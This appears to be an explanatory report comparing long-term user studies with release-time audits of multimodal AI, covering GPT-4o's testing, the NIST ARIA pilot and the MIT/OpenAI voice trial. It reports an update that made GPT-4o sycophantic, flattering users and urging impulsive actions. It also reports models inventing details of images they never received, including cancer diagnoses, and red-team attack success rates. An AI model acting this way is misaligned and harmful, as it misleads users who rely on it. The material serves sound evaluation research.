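# Long-term studies of how multimodal AI affects its users, compared with audits at release

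## The proposal and the ideas behind it

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models usually test them for safety around the time of release. Testers send the model many prompts and score its answers, and the company publishes the results in a document called a system card. This works well for faults that appear in a single answer, such as a slur or working instructions for a weapon. Some researchers doubt that it is enough for multimodal models, which take in or produce speech, images or video as well as text. They worry about harmful changes in users that may take weeks or months to appear.

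Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026) made the proposal in a short passage near the end of *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, a survey of the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT. They wrote that voice and image bring new harms "related to privacy, manipulation, identity, and grounding", which call for longitudinal studies "rather than one-off release-time audits". They want researchers to follow users during real deployment and record how a model changes trust, vulnerability, persuasion and unequal treatment over time. They do not think it would be enough to score models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts with a scoring rule.

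Their reason is that modalities (channels such as text, voice and image) can act on one another. A voice can make a system more persuasive, an image can make a statement seem more credible, and the two together can strengthen the impression that the system perceives the world or that somebody is there. A tester who scores the transcript and the image separately would miss an effect that depends on the combination. The survey reviews published documents, and its passage on multimodal harms presents these interactions as possibilities, without data.

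### Grounding

Afridi and colleagues leave "grounding" undefined, and the word has two meanings. Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021) found in *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP* that researchers who build language software use it for any link between words and something outside the text, such as a database or a photograph. In this sense, a model grounds "blue sweater" if it can find the sweater in a picture. Cognitive scientists use the word for the process by which two speakers establish the shared information they need to understand each other, for instance by asking which coat the other person means. An illusion of grounding could therefore mean that a system seems to see something it does not, or that it seems to share an understanding it lacks.

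In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images in 20 categories without supplying the images. GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other models tested confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. The researchers also asked Gemini-3-Pro to diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. It diagnosed some disease more often than it reported normal findings, and melanoma and heart attack were among its frequent diagnoses. A person whose photograph of a mole failed to upload could therefore receive a cancer diagnosis.

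Benchmarks had hidden the problem because, even without any images, four leading models kept on average 70–80% of their usual accuracy on six widely used tests of visual understanding. But Asadi and colleagues exposed the fault by scoring outputs, and a test at release could easily do the same. Their experiment does not show whether users stop checking a model's answers about photographs after months of good ones.

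### Measuring a change in people

A release-time audit is a set of safety tests that a developer or outside tester runs on a model once, around its release. One such test might check how often the model refuses to identify a stranger from a voice recording. In a longitudinal study, researchers measure the same people several times, for example by asking them about loneliness every week for two months. A user-centred study measures outcomes in users and the people around them, such as whether people verify medical advice before acting on it. In a field study, researchers observe people using a system in their ordinary lives, perhaps through diaries. A study can be longitudinal, user-centred and conducted in the field, but an hour-long laboratory experiment on trust is only user-centred.

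Suppose a field study finds more loneliness among people who talk to a chatbot every day. The chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may seek it out. A randomised trial separates these explanations by letting chance decide who uses the chatbot and who joins a control group, which goes without it or uses a plainer version. Chance tends to make the groups alike at the start, even in traits nobody measured, so researchers can attribute a later difference to the chatbot if it is larger than luck would produce. This reasoning applies only to what researchers assign at random. If a trial assigns people to voice or text but lets them choose how long to talk, it supports a causal conclusion about voice but not about long conversations.

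Researchers often express the difference between two groups as an effect size, *d*. They divide the gap between the groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary around the average. If the standard deviation on a loneliness scale is 10 points and one group averages 2 points more than the other, *d* is 0.2, which most researchers would call small. At a *d* of 0.5, a medium effect, the average member of the higher group scores above roughly 69% of the other group.

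Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *Long-term Measurements* that each design has limitations. Trials isolate causes, but some participants drop out before the end (attrition), and most trials last only weeks. People may also behave differently when they know that researchers log their chats. Field studies capture natural behaviour over longer periods but cannot establish causes by themselves.

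### Evidence that modalities interact

Studies of people give mixed evidence on whether images make claims more believable. Psychologists call one such effect truthiness: a claim seems truer when it comes with a related picture, even if the picture is no evidence for it. In experiments, participants judge trivia claims such as "Macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches", some with a picture (here, of macadamia nuts) and some without. Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues (2020), in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, report that earlier experiments found an average effect of *d* = 0.23 in favour of claims with pictures. Three of their own four experiments compared claims with and without pictures, and the pictures made no difference. However, *Images Amplify Misinformation Sharing in Vision-Language Models* (2025) cites work by Tseng and Yuan,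 who found that fake science news seemed more credible as an image than as plain text. Truthiness also appears only when the same person sees some claims with pictures and some without, so the effect might not make an assistant more believable if it illustrated every answer.

Richer channels also seem to be only slightly more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cites well-powered research that found only a slight advantage for video over text in political messages. That research compares recorded messages, and a voice that responds to the listener could have a different effect.

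Modalities can also interact inside the model. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm a user's views regardless of their merit. The researchers asked a question aloud and then gave a misleading hint in either text or synthetic speech. In one condition, the score for susceptibility to the hint rose from 14.66 with text to 37.42 with speech. Auditors can find such interactions before release if they test modalities in combination.

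The evidence that repetition makes statements seem truer is stronger than the evidence that pictures do. Nadarevic and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a pooled analysis of many experiments, in which people rated statements they had seen before as truer than new ones, with a *d* of about 0.50. Their own experiments found the same tendency, even for statements from sources with little credibility. The effects of repeated use are therefore a stronger reason for long studies than any special power of voice or images.

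### The three named harms

In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) treat privacy loss as losing control over personal information that a system collects, infers, keeps or reuses beyond what the person understands or allows. For example, a user might mention an employer, a medicine and a street name in separate chats, and the assistant might combine them into a profile the user never agreed to.

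Manipulation is influence that hides its purpose or exploits a weakness, and so undermines a person's own choice. For example, a companion app might remember a user's fear of abandonment and bring it up when the user tries to cancel a subscription. Persuasion is a wider category that also includes changing people's minds with good reasons, which often benefits them.

Identity confusion is a mistaken or unstable belief about who or what one is dealing with, or a blurring of one's own identity from using a system. For example, a father might mistake a cloned voice on the telephone for his daughter's. Afridi and colleagues mention synthesizing voices without consent and identifying speakers from their voices among the risks that become ordinary once people talk to a model.

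These examples differ in how much they depend on time. The cloned voice can deceive someone in a single call, and a test of voice imitation at release could reveal the danger. Building the profile takes several conversations. The companion app example depends on a history in which the user has disclosed a fear and come to care about the companion.

### The argument for following users

The reasoning behind the proposal has three premises and a conclusion:

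1. Some harms are changes in a person.
2. Such changes can depend on the person's history of use.
3. Release-time auditors score a model's outputs.
4. A clean audit therefore does not show that sustained use is safe.

Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) provide much of the support for these premises in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, though their examples come from text chatbots. A tester can detect manipulative language in a reply without learning whether it swayed anyone, or classify a reply as empathetic without learning whether it fostered unhealthy dependence. They also write that tests of single replies can miss problems in a conversation, because every reply may look benign while the repeated pattern does damage, or because the troubling behaviour may appear only after several turns. They add that most tests assume one universal user, although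 people differ in expertise and state of mind, and models adapt to them.

The premise about auditors has exceptions. For the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), for example, OpenAI tested how much the model's voice persuaded people and questioned them again a week later. The premise about history is an empirical claim that has to be shown separately for each harm. The conclusion is that a clean audit does not establish whether sustained use is safe, and sustained use may still be harmless.

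Auditors may also become able to detect some long-term effects at release. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that once human experiments have tied a pattern in a model's behaviour to an effect on people, testers can easily look for that pattern in later models. Long studies would still be needed to establish the link, but quicker checks could then replace them for much of the routine work. Auditors could also simulate long-term use. *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (2026) ran six models through 30 days of conversation with simulated users, and some risks emerged only after repeated interaction. Li and colleagues accept such tests as a way to explore a system's behaviour but warn that distress or dependence in a simulated user does not establish it in a person.

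The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an official assessment that more than 100 independent experts helped to write, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the fact that tests before deployment do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

### The Trajectory Neglect Thesis

Li and colleagues call this argument the Trajectory Neglect Thesis. It holds that people underestimate harms that depend on a history of AI use when safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs or identifiable incidents. They want to stop people from concluding that a system is safe for sustained use because testers found no unacceptable response in a sample.

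They give three reasons why gradual harm is hard to see. First, it involves no single event that people would notice. Anyone can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, but a slow loss of confidence in one's own judgement leaves no such record. Second, its cause is hard to identify. A person who grows isolated while using an assistant may be reacting to the assistant, may have turned to it because they were already isolated, or both. Third, it is hard to measure, because researchers must choose an outcome, a starting point and a duration, and an average can hide harm to a subgroup.

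The thesis comes with a caution: "Nor is every change in a user evidence of harm." Advice is supposed to change people, and Li and colleagues cite research in which AI companions momentarily relieved loneliness over a week of use. Anyone who alleges harm must identify an adverse outcome and examine how it relates to AI use.

Li and colleagues also answer the objection that long studies are costly and may delay useful products. They would scale the evidence required to the product's role, so a tool for one isolated task would need far less than a persistent personal adviser. Their position paper draws on research into social media, and they use the parallel with AI to guide what researchers should measure, not as proof that repeated use does damage.

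### Repetition and dependence on history

A harm can become common over a year simply because people use a system often. That alone does not require a long study, as a short calculation shows. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the probability that at least one of *n* queries produces a bad output as

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ),

where each *p* is the chance for one query. The same formula works for one person's daily sessions. If every session carries a 0.1% chance of harm, the chance of escaping harm in one session is 0.999, and the chance of escaping it for a year is 0.999 multiplied by itself 365 times, or about 0.69. Around 31% of daily users would come to harm within the year. An auditor who had measured the 0.1% could have worked this out before release.

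The calculation assumes that the chance is the same for everyone and stays fixed. The hypothetical cases below all start from an average chance of 0.1% in the first session.

| Chance of harm per session | Users harmed within 365 daily sessions |
|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1% for everyone | 31% |
| Stays at 1% for one user in ten, zero for the rest | 10% |
| Rises by 0.001 percentage points each session, to 0.46% | 64% |
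| Stays at 0.1% for 30 sessions, then falls to zero | 3% |

An auditor could still calculate the result for the vulnerable tenth of users by testing the model with a varied enough group of people. But in the rising and falling cases, first sessions contain no information about the later risk. The risk might grow as a user comes to trust the system and discloses more, or as the system's memory fills. It might shrink as the user learns where the system fails.

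The order and timing of events can matter even when their number is the same. Mitchell and colleagues compare a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation with one who mentions them once a week for ten weeks. The single conversation may reflect curiosity, while the weekly pattern may indicate a more serious risk.

Part of this dependence on history comes from the system, and testers can measure it before release by filling a model's memory with months of invented conversation and scoring what it does next. The rest comes from the user, so researchers have to observe the same people in, say, the first and tenth weeks to learn whether they check answers less often over time.

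## A release-time audit and its extensions: GPT-4o

OpenAI's audit of GPT-4o is a detailed example of testing a multimodal model at release. GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced, accepted any mix of text, speech, images and video. It replied to speech after about a third of a second on average, roughly the pace of human conversation. Afridi and colleagues describe it as the model that made speech central to the GPT series. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and published the *GPT-4o System Card*, which is mostly about spoken conversation, on 8 August.

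### How OpenAI tested speech

More than 100 outside red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, tested GPT-4o between early March and late June 2024. Together they spoke 45 languages. The first ten had only single exchanges with an unfinished version, while the 65 people in the final phase held live conversations through the iPhone app. OpenAI designed several of the scored tests in response to the red teamers' findings.

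OpenAI also converted existing written tests into speech. A speech generator read each prompt aloud, GPT-4o answered, and OpenAI usually scored only the words of the answer. This let the company reuse many tests, but a synthetic voice reading a clean prompt lacks the background noise, changing intonation and overlapping talk of real use. Scoring only the words also cannot show whether a warm, confident tone made a doubtful answer more convincing.

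OpenAI acknowledged these limitations in the *GPT-4o System Card*. OpenAI also had anecdotal evidence that echoes, poor sound quality and interruptions weakened the model's safeguards. On the converted tests, however, GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers nearly as often in audio (93%) as in text (95%).

### Voices, identities and inferences

During testing, GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice. OpenAI trained the model to use only preset voices, which it had created with actors, and added a program that checks the voice while the model is talking and ends the conversation if it departs from the chosen preset. In OpenAI's internal tests, the program caught every meaningful departure, and about 4% of its alarms in English were false. OpenAI judged the remaining risk minimal.

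Another set of tests covered speaker identification. OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to refuse to identify anyone, even a celebrity, from their voice, but still to recognise famous quotations. If a stranger recited "four score and seven years ago", for example, the model should name Abraham Lincoln as the source. An early version refused in 83% of the tests that called for a refusal, and the released version refused in 98%. Correct answers to the permitted requests rose from 70% to 83%.

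OpenAI also tested what the model would infer about a speaker. GPT-4o was supposed to refuse questions about traits that a voice cannot reveal, such as intelligence or religion, and to answer cautiously about traits that a listener could plausibly hear, such as an accent. According to the *GPT-4o System Card*, the early version handled 60% of the test requests correctly, and the released version handled 84%.

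A tester can find all of these faults in a single reply, and the scores helped OpenAI reduce them. But the scores do not cover privacy losses that build up over many conversations. OpenAI paid less attention to images. It evaluated GPT-4o's vision and reported no risks beyond those it had described for earlier GPT-4 models.

### Persuasion and emotional reliance

To assess persuasion, OpenAI measured changes in people rather than only scoring outputs. In the text experiments, participants read articles by GPT-4o or talked with it about political topics, and OpenAI compared the effect on their opinions with that of articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was not more persuasive than the writers overall, but it was in three of twelve comparisons. OpenAI rated the persuasion risk from text as medium, by a small margin, under thresholds fixed in advance.

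In the voice experiment, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states where one party was expected to win the Senate race easily. Participants listened to a recorded clip or held a conversation, with either GPT-4o or a human speaking, and OpenAI measured the effect on their hypothetical party preferences. Clips by GPT-4o shifted opinion 78% as much as human clips did, and conversations with it 65% as much as conversations with a person. A week later, the effects of GPT-4o were close to zero, at 0.8% for conversations and −0.72% for clips. OpenAI rated the voice a low risk.

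OpenAI asked the same people again, which made this part of its release-time audit a very short longitudinal study. Participants encountered the persuasive material only once, so the result is evidence that one conversation leaves little lasting effect. People who talk to an assistant every day might respond differently as they come to trust it.

OpenAI had less to report about emotional reliance. Some early users spoke to GPT-4o as if they had formed a bond with it, for example by saying "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought such remarks looked harmless but wanted to know how emotional reliance might develop over longer periods. It called for studies of more varied groups of users, by independent academics as well as its own staff.

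OpenAI thought talking to GPT-4o might comfort lonely people, but might also reduce their need for human company and affect healthy relationships. It also wondered whether the model might affect users' manners, because it lets them interrupt at any time, which people usually find rude. A system that remembers personal details and completes tasks might be both more useful and easier to become dependent on.

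The *GPT-4o System Card* therefore contains an early version of the argument for following users, written by the company that carried out the audit. OpenAI would have held back the model if it had scored high on cybersecurity, biological and other weapons, persuasion or model autonomy, but emotional reliance was not one of these risks. OpenAI promised further research on emotional reliance, and then worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on a four-week trial of voice and text.

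### The update that OpenAI withdrew

An audit describes the version of a model that its testers used, and OpenAI kept changing GPT-4o. By the spring of 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. On 24 and 25 April, it rolled out an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

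By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had seen that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, to limit the damage, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It explained the episode on 2 May in a post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

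The update had gone through several kinds of checks:

- Offline evaluations, which score answers to fixed sets of prompts on mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality, generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations dealt mainly with malicious users, although they also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
- A small share of users tried the new version in an A/B test, in which a company gives different versions to different users and compares the results. They seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, preferences and patterns of use.
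- Experienced staff talked with the model at length. Some of them reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-launch checks measured it. The company was also researching emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the launch process. Although a few testers were uneasy about the update, managers launched it because users in the A/B test had responded well. OpenAI later said this was "the wrong call".

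The cause seems to have been a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI trains a model by rewarding answers that score well on a weighted mix of such signals. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed the new signals had weakened the main one, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI had also seen the model's memory of a user make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so in general.

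Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations, but it did not commit to following users for longer.

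### What a benchmark or a longer study would have caught

OpenAI's fuller post-mortem suggests that the main problem was a missing benchmark. Its first explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), sounds more like an argument for longer studies. In it, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered "how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time".

A better benchmark would have caught the model's excessive agreement, which is visible in individual answers. That is why OpenAI could recognise it within about three days of the launch. A tester could write a hundred messages from users who are about to put their savings into a hopeless business, and count how often the model raises the obvious objections. Running the same messages through the old and new versions would have revealed the change before anyone outside the company used the new one. A little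 more testing might have been enough, since experts had already sensed that something was wrong.

OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o's sycophancy could raise concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour, but it published no measurements of these effects. Measuring them would have required a longer study, because a benchmark can't show how many flattered users later quit their jobs or stop asking friends for advice. Researchers have since run trials on the effects of sycophancy over several weeks.

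Running the A/B test for longer might not have helped. If the novelty of being flattered had worn off, the ratings might have fallen and given OpenAI a warning. But if users had kept enjoying it, another month of thumbs-up ratings would have made the update look even better. The test needed to measure other outcomes, such as whether people later regretted acting on the model's advice.

People also change how they use a model in ways that an auditor cannot foresee. OpenAI said that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier, before the GPT-4o audit.

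### The case for extending the audit

Critics of the proposal can reasonably cite the April failure. If developers can miss something as visible as flattery, they may gain more from improving their audits than from following users for months. Additional tests cost little, put no users at risk and give results before release. They are also fast, which matters when companies replace their models so often. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, about one every ten weeks, so a three-month study of one version could easily end after that version had been replaced.

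Speed matters less for a trial of a behaviour that many versions share, such as sycophancy, because the results still apply after any one model is replaced. But it also matters how much auditors can learn without such trials. They could repeat their tests on every version, simulate long periods of use, or include ordinary people in the testing.

### Repeating a benchmark across versions

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, repeated one benchmark across two generations of models from four companies. Twenty-six experienced red teamers wrote 726 prompts that tried to get help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour. Half of the prompts combined text with an image, and each of these had a text-only equivalent. Trained raters, who did not know which model had produced an answer, gave 82,256 ratings of harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5.

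The table below gives the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced harmful content.

| Company | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 19% | GPT-5: 27% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.5: 9% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 19% |
| Mistral | Pixtral 12B: 62% | Pixtral Large: 55% |
| Alibaba | Qwen VL Plus: 39% | Qwen Omni: 34% |

Newer models were therefore not reliably safer. The totals also hide differences between modalities. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, the success rate rose from 9% to 27% for prompts with images but fell from 30% to 26% for text-only prompts. A company that repeated only its text tests would have seen a small improvement.

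The exact sizes of these changes are uncertain. Ford and colleagues give different rates for the earlier models elsewhere in the paper, including about 7% for GPT-4o with images and 4% with text alone. Rates rise for the OpenAI and Anthropic models in both sets of figures, but Alibaba's clearly improve only in the table. The panel of raters also shrank from 17 people to 12, and a different panel may judge harm more or less strictly.

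Refusals further complicate the comparison because Ford and colleagues placed them in the lowest category of harm, so a model could score well by declining to answer. The later OpenAI and Anthropic models refused less often than the earlier ones, and some of their apparent decline in safety may come from answering more questions, including legitimate ones.

The evaluation that Ford and colleagues call longitudinal followed a series of models, not a group of users. Each test was a single exchange in American English, with still images and no audio, and the model started fresh each time. Repeating such tests is a good way to find faults that return or get worse with an update. This benchmark did not test for sycophancy; if it had, it would have exposed the April change in GPT-4o.

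### Simulated users

Auditors can examine longer periods of use by having one language model play the user and another play the assistant. The auditor writes a persona, such as a student who has just moved to a new city and knows nobody, and the two models converse over many sessions. This exposes no one to a harmful system and lets the auditor run thousands of versions of the same scenario. Mitchell and colleagues report that researchers have used such simulations to study chatbots that are sycophantic or reinforce delusions, which would be hard to justify testing on vulnerable people.

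Simulation is particularly useful for finding changes in the assistant. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which the accumulated conversation was enough to make models give delusional responses. A tester who sent each prompt in a new conversation would miss this.

The simulated user is the weaker half of the method. Most current simulations cover only a few sessions, and longer ones tend to drift into unrealistic situations because a person's life can go so many ways. A real student may make a friend, fail an exam or lose interest in the chatbot. Models also tend to use stereotypes when a tester asks them to play a member of a particular group. Mitchell and colleagues add that a simulation cannot reveal kinds of risk that are absent from the model's training data.

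This last limitation is serious for a method meant to give early warning. People may respond to a talking, seeing assistant in ways that nobody has yet described, and a model has little basis for imitating those responses.

As Li and colleagues warned, a simulation also cannot establish emotional dependence, which means distress at losing access together with a felt need for the system. If the simulated student cancels an evening out to keep talking to the assistant, the tester can usefully check whether the assistant encouraged the decision or suggested going out. But the student's words come from a language model continuing a story about loneliness, so they can't be used to estimate how many real students would stay at home.

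### Testing with people: the ARIA programme

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to include people in the evaluation itself through a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). In a 2024 draft plan for ARIA, which does not certify products, NIST proposed to study "the combined system of models and people" instead of the model alone. Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that human testers can reveal good and bad effects that nobody had anticipated.

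*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, for which five organisations submitted seven applications. NIST tested them at three levels. In model testing, it sent each application a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people used it for an ordinary purpose and stopped when they had what they needed.

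The testers worked on three harmless tasks in place of more serious ones. An application that had to discuss television series without giving away the plot represented protecting private or dangerous information. A meal planner that had to respect dietary needs represented risks from personalisation, such as harmful bias. A travel planner represented the risk of a model confidently stating falsehoods. These substitutes let NIST test the applications safely, but a spoiler does far less harm to a person than the exposure of a medical secret.

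Seven annotators then examined 508 conversations. The testers also filled in a questionnaire after each task, in which they rated the information and stated whether they trusted the application, could rely on it and would use it again. NIST combined the two kinds of evidence in a score from 0 to 10, with higher numbers for greater risk. The example results published by NIST (2025) concern one risk, that an application does not do its job validly and reliably:

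| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B: television without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C: meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another, because each had a different task. But the same application's risk score also varied between levels of testing. For the television application, ordinary use produced the highest risk score. The questionnaires help explain this. Field testers gave poor marks for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, but their answers put the risk from revealed spoilers at zero. For the meal planner, the fixed prompts produced the highest risk score and ordinary use the lowest. Adding people to an evaluation can therefore make a system look either safer or more dangerous.

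The pilot was partly user-centred but not longitudinal. Testers exchanged text messages with an application and answered the questions straight afterwards, so NIST captured their first impressions. The questionnaire included questions about trust, but the example scores in the table leave out those answers. NIST had suggested a more ambitious design in 2024, in which field testing might involve several thousand people over multiple sessions, with control conditions. Such a study could begin to measure whether trust grows with use and whether people check fewer answers as a result.

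Since the pilot, NIST has published guidance that other organisations can use to build such evaluations. According to NIST, a manual on planning ARIA-style evaluations came out on 18 September 2026. In August the agency had released a more general draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and invited comments until October. The draft sets out four stages for organisations to follow in designing their own tests of a system's real-world effects, including tests of multimodal models.

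NIST also continues to develop benchmarks. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes a programme that tests how well models analyse images they could not have seen in training. This should make the scores more trustworthy, but the programme again does not study users.

### Three assumptions about harm

Even a much larger audit may rest on mistaken ideas about harm. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (Cha, 2026), a position paper from Microsoft Research and Stanford University, argues that many audits make three assumptions unsuited to systems that adapt to their users.

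Many auditors assume that they can define harm without studying real use. They test a model that has no memory of the person, although the product may adapt its tone, assumptions and advice to each user's history. Cha focuses on experiential harms, which users can recognise and report as unpleasant. A researcher who sees only the output may not know that it touched on something painful from an earlier conversation.

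Auditors also tend to treat harm as uniform within a group. In the *GPT-4o System Card*, for example, OpenAI compared the model's performance on its own preset voices with its performance on 27 voices from speakers in many countries, and found only small differences that could be due to chance. This is a sensible way to check whether a model understands some speakers poorly, but it doesn't capture cases where two people with the same background hear the same remark differently. Cha is concerned with these ambiguous cases and accepts that people broadly agree about slurs and open abuse.

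Many audits also treat harm as static. Cha gives the example of a user who at first enjoys food recommendations that match their culture but later sees them as a stereotype. The recommendations may not have changed, in which case repeating a benchmark would show no difference.

Cha draws on existing research and offers no new measurements of how often audits miss such harms. The focus on what users can report also leaves out some of the harms that matter most here. People who enjoy flattery have no reason to complain about it, as the A/B test of the April update showed, and a person may not notice manipulation while it is working. Researchers would need to measure behaviour and wellbeing as well as complaints.

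Cha argues that relying on a system to learn what hurts each user and avoid it would put an unequal burden on users. Models tend to reflect the outlook of Western, educated and relatively wealthy people, who would rarely need to correct them. Others would get more unsuitable answers and would have to explain repeatedly what was wrong, without knowing whether the explanations had any effect. They might also have to reveal their religion, a disability or a painful experience to get the treatment that other people receive by default.

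Cha would let users mark a harmful moment during a conversation and optionally explain it. They could also adopt or reject descriptions of harm written by people with similar experiences, so they wouldn't have to write every explanation themselves. Participation would be voluntary, and nobody's safety should depend on it. Studies that follow people for months raise the same concern, because the participants with the most to report may also have to give up the most time and privacy.

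## Text against voice over four weeks: the MIT and OpenAI trial

After the audit of GPT-4o, OpenAI studied emotional reliance with the MIT Media Lab. For four weeks, 981 people talked to ChatGPT by text or by voice, and the researchers tracked how lonely they became and how much they depended on ChatGPT. The team first reported that voice had advantages over text, but later reported no significant difference between them.

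### The design

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They used CloudResearch, an online service that finds people for studies, to recruit adults in the United States who spoke fluent English, and paid each participant $100 for completing the trial.

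Chance decided how each person would talk to ChatGPT:

- **Text:** ordinary ChatGPT, with typed messages only.
- **Neutral voice:** spoken conversation, with instructions that made the model more professional.
- **Engaging voice:** spoken conversation, with instructions that made the model more responsive and expressive, both in its intonation and in what it said.

Participants were also randomly assigned one of three kinds of topic. Some could choose any subject. Others received a daily prompt for the kind of personal conversation they might have with a companion chatbot, such as asking for help reflecting on what they were grateful for. The rest received a non-personal prompt, such as whether remote work makes companies more productive. Combining the three modes and three kinds of topic gave nine groups of about 109 people.

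The researchers measured four outcomes with questionnaires.

| Outcome | Questionnaire | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Short form of the UCLA Loneliness Scale | 1 to 4 |
| Social interaction with real people | Lubben Social Network Scale | 0 to 5 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | Affective Dependence Scale | 1 to 5 |
| Problematic use, such as preoccupation or loss of control | Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | 1 to 5 |

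High scores are bad on every scale except the one for social interaction.

The two voice conditions used the same pair of ChatGPT voices, so comparing them isolates the effect of a more engaging manner. Comparing text with voice is harder to interpret, because the text group had ChatGPT's default personality and both voice groups had a modified one. A group that typed to an equally expressive ChatGPT would have separated the effect of hearing a voice from that of a warmer manner.

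Attrition was also heavy, with only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled completing the trial and remaining in the analysis. Losses this large can make the groups differ if, say, people who dislike speaking aloud to a computer leave the voice groups while similar people stay in the text group.

### Two readings of the same data

The researchers announced their results in March 2025. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), written jointly with the MIT Media Lab, described the effects of voice as mixed. Brief use of voice was associated with better wellbeing than text, and prolonged daily use with worse outcomes. The March version of the paper reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, but this advantage shrank among heavy users.

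The early interpretation also linked personal conversations to more loneliness but, at moderate levels of use, to less dependence and problematic use. Non-personal conversations tended to be linked to more dependence, especially among heavy users.

The later version, Fang, Liu and colleagues' *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), withdrew these conclusions. Its abstract states that "No significant effects were detected from experimental conditions", which include both the mode and the topic. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

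The March paper already contained the basis for the later reading, because its two kinds of analysis gave different results. A mixed model, which allows for the fact that several measurements of one person tend to resemble each other, showed no significant effect of voice. An ordinary regression, which fits a single equation to all the data, did show an effect.

The ordinary regression had 4,896 degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of independent pieces of information behind an estimate. Only 981 people took part, and five measurements of each would make 4,905, so the regression seems to have treated one person's repeated answers as answers from five different people. This makes a result look more certain than it is. If everyone had given nearly the same answers all five times, the calculated margin of error would have been less than half the correct size.

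The number of comparisons also made chance findings likely. The trial compared two voice conditions, two restricted kinds of topic and their four combinations with the text group that could discuss anything. That makes eight comparisons for each of four outcomes, or 32 tests. If nothing had any effect, researchers using the usual 5% threshold would still expect one or two significant results.

For these reasons, the later reading is the better guide to what the trial found. However, a non-significant result does not rule out a small effect. With about 327 people in each mode, a simple comparison of two modes has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *d* = 0.22. A comparison of two of the nine groups has the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.38. Adjusting for people's initial scores makes a trial more sensitive, but it could still easily miss a very small average effect,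 or a large one confined to a few people.

### Why holding time constant misleads

The early reading compared text and voice users who had spent equal time with the chatbot. This was a more basic problem than its margin of error, because the mode itself affected how long people talked. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, and users of the engaging voice averaged 6.16 minutes.

Holding time constant to compare a minute of voice with a minute of text can mislead, because the researchers assigned the mode at random but let people choose how long they used it. Six minutes is typical for a voice user but unusually long for a text user, so people matched on time may differ in many ways besides the mode.

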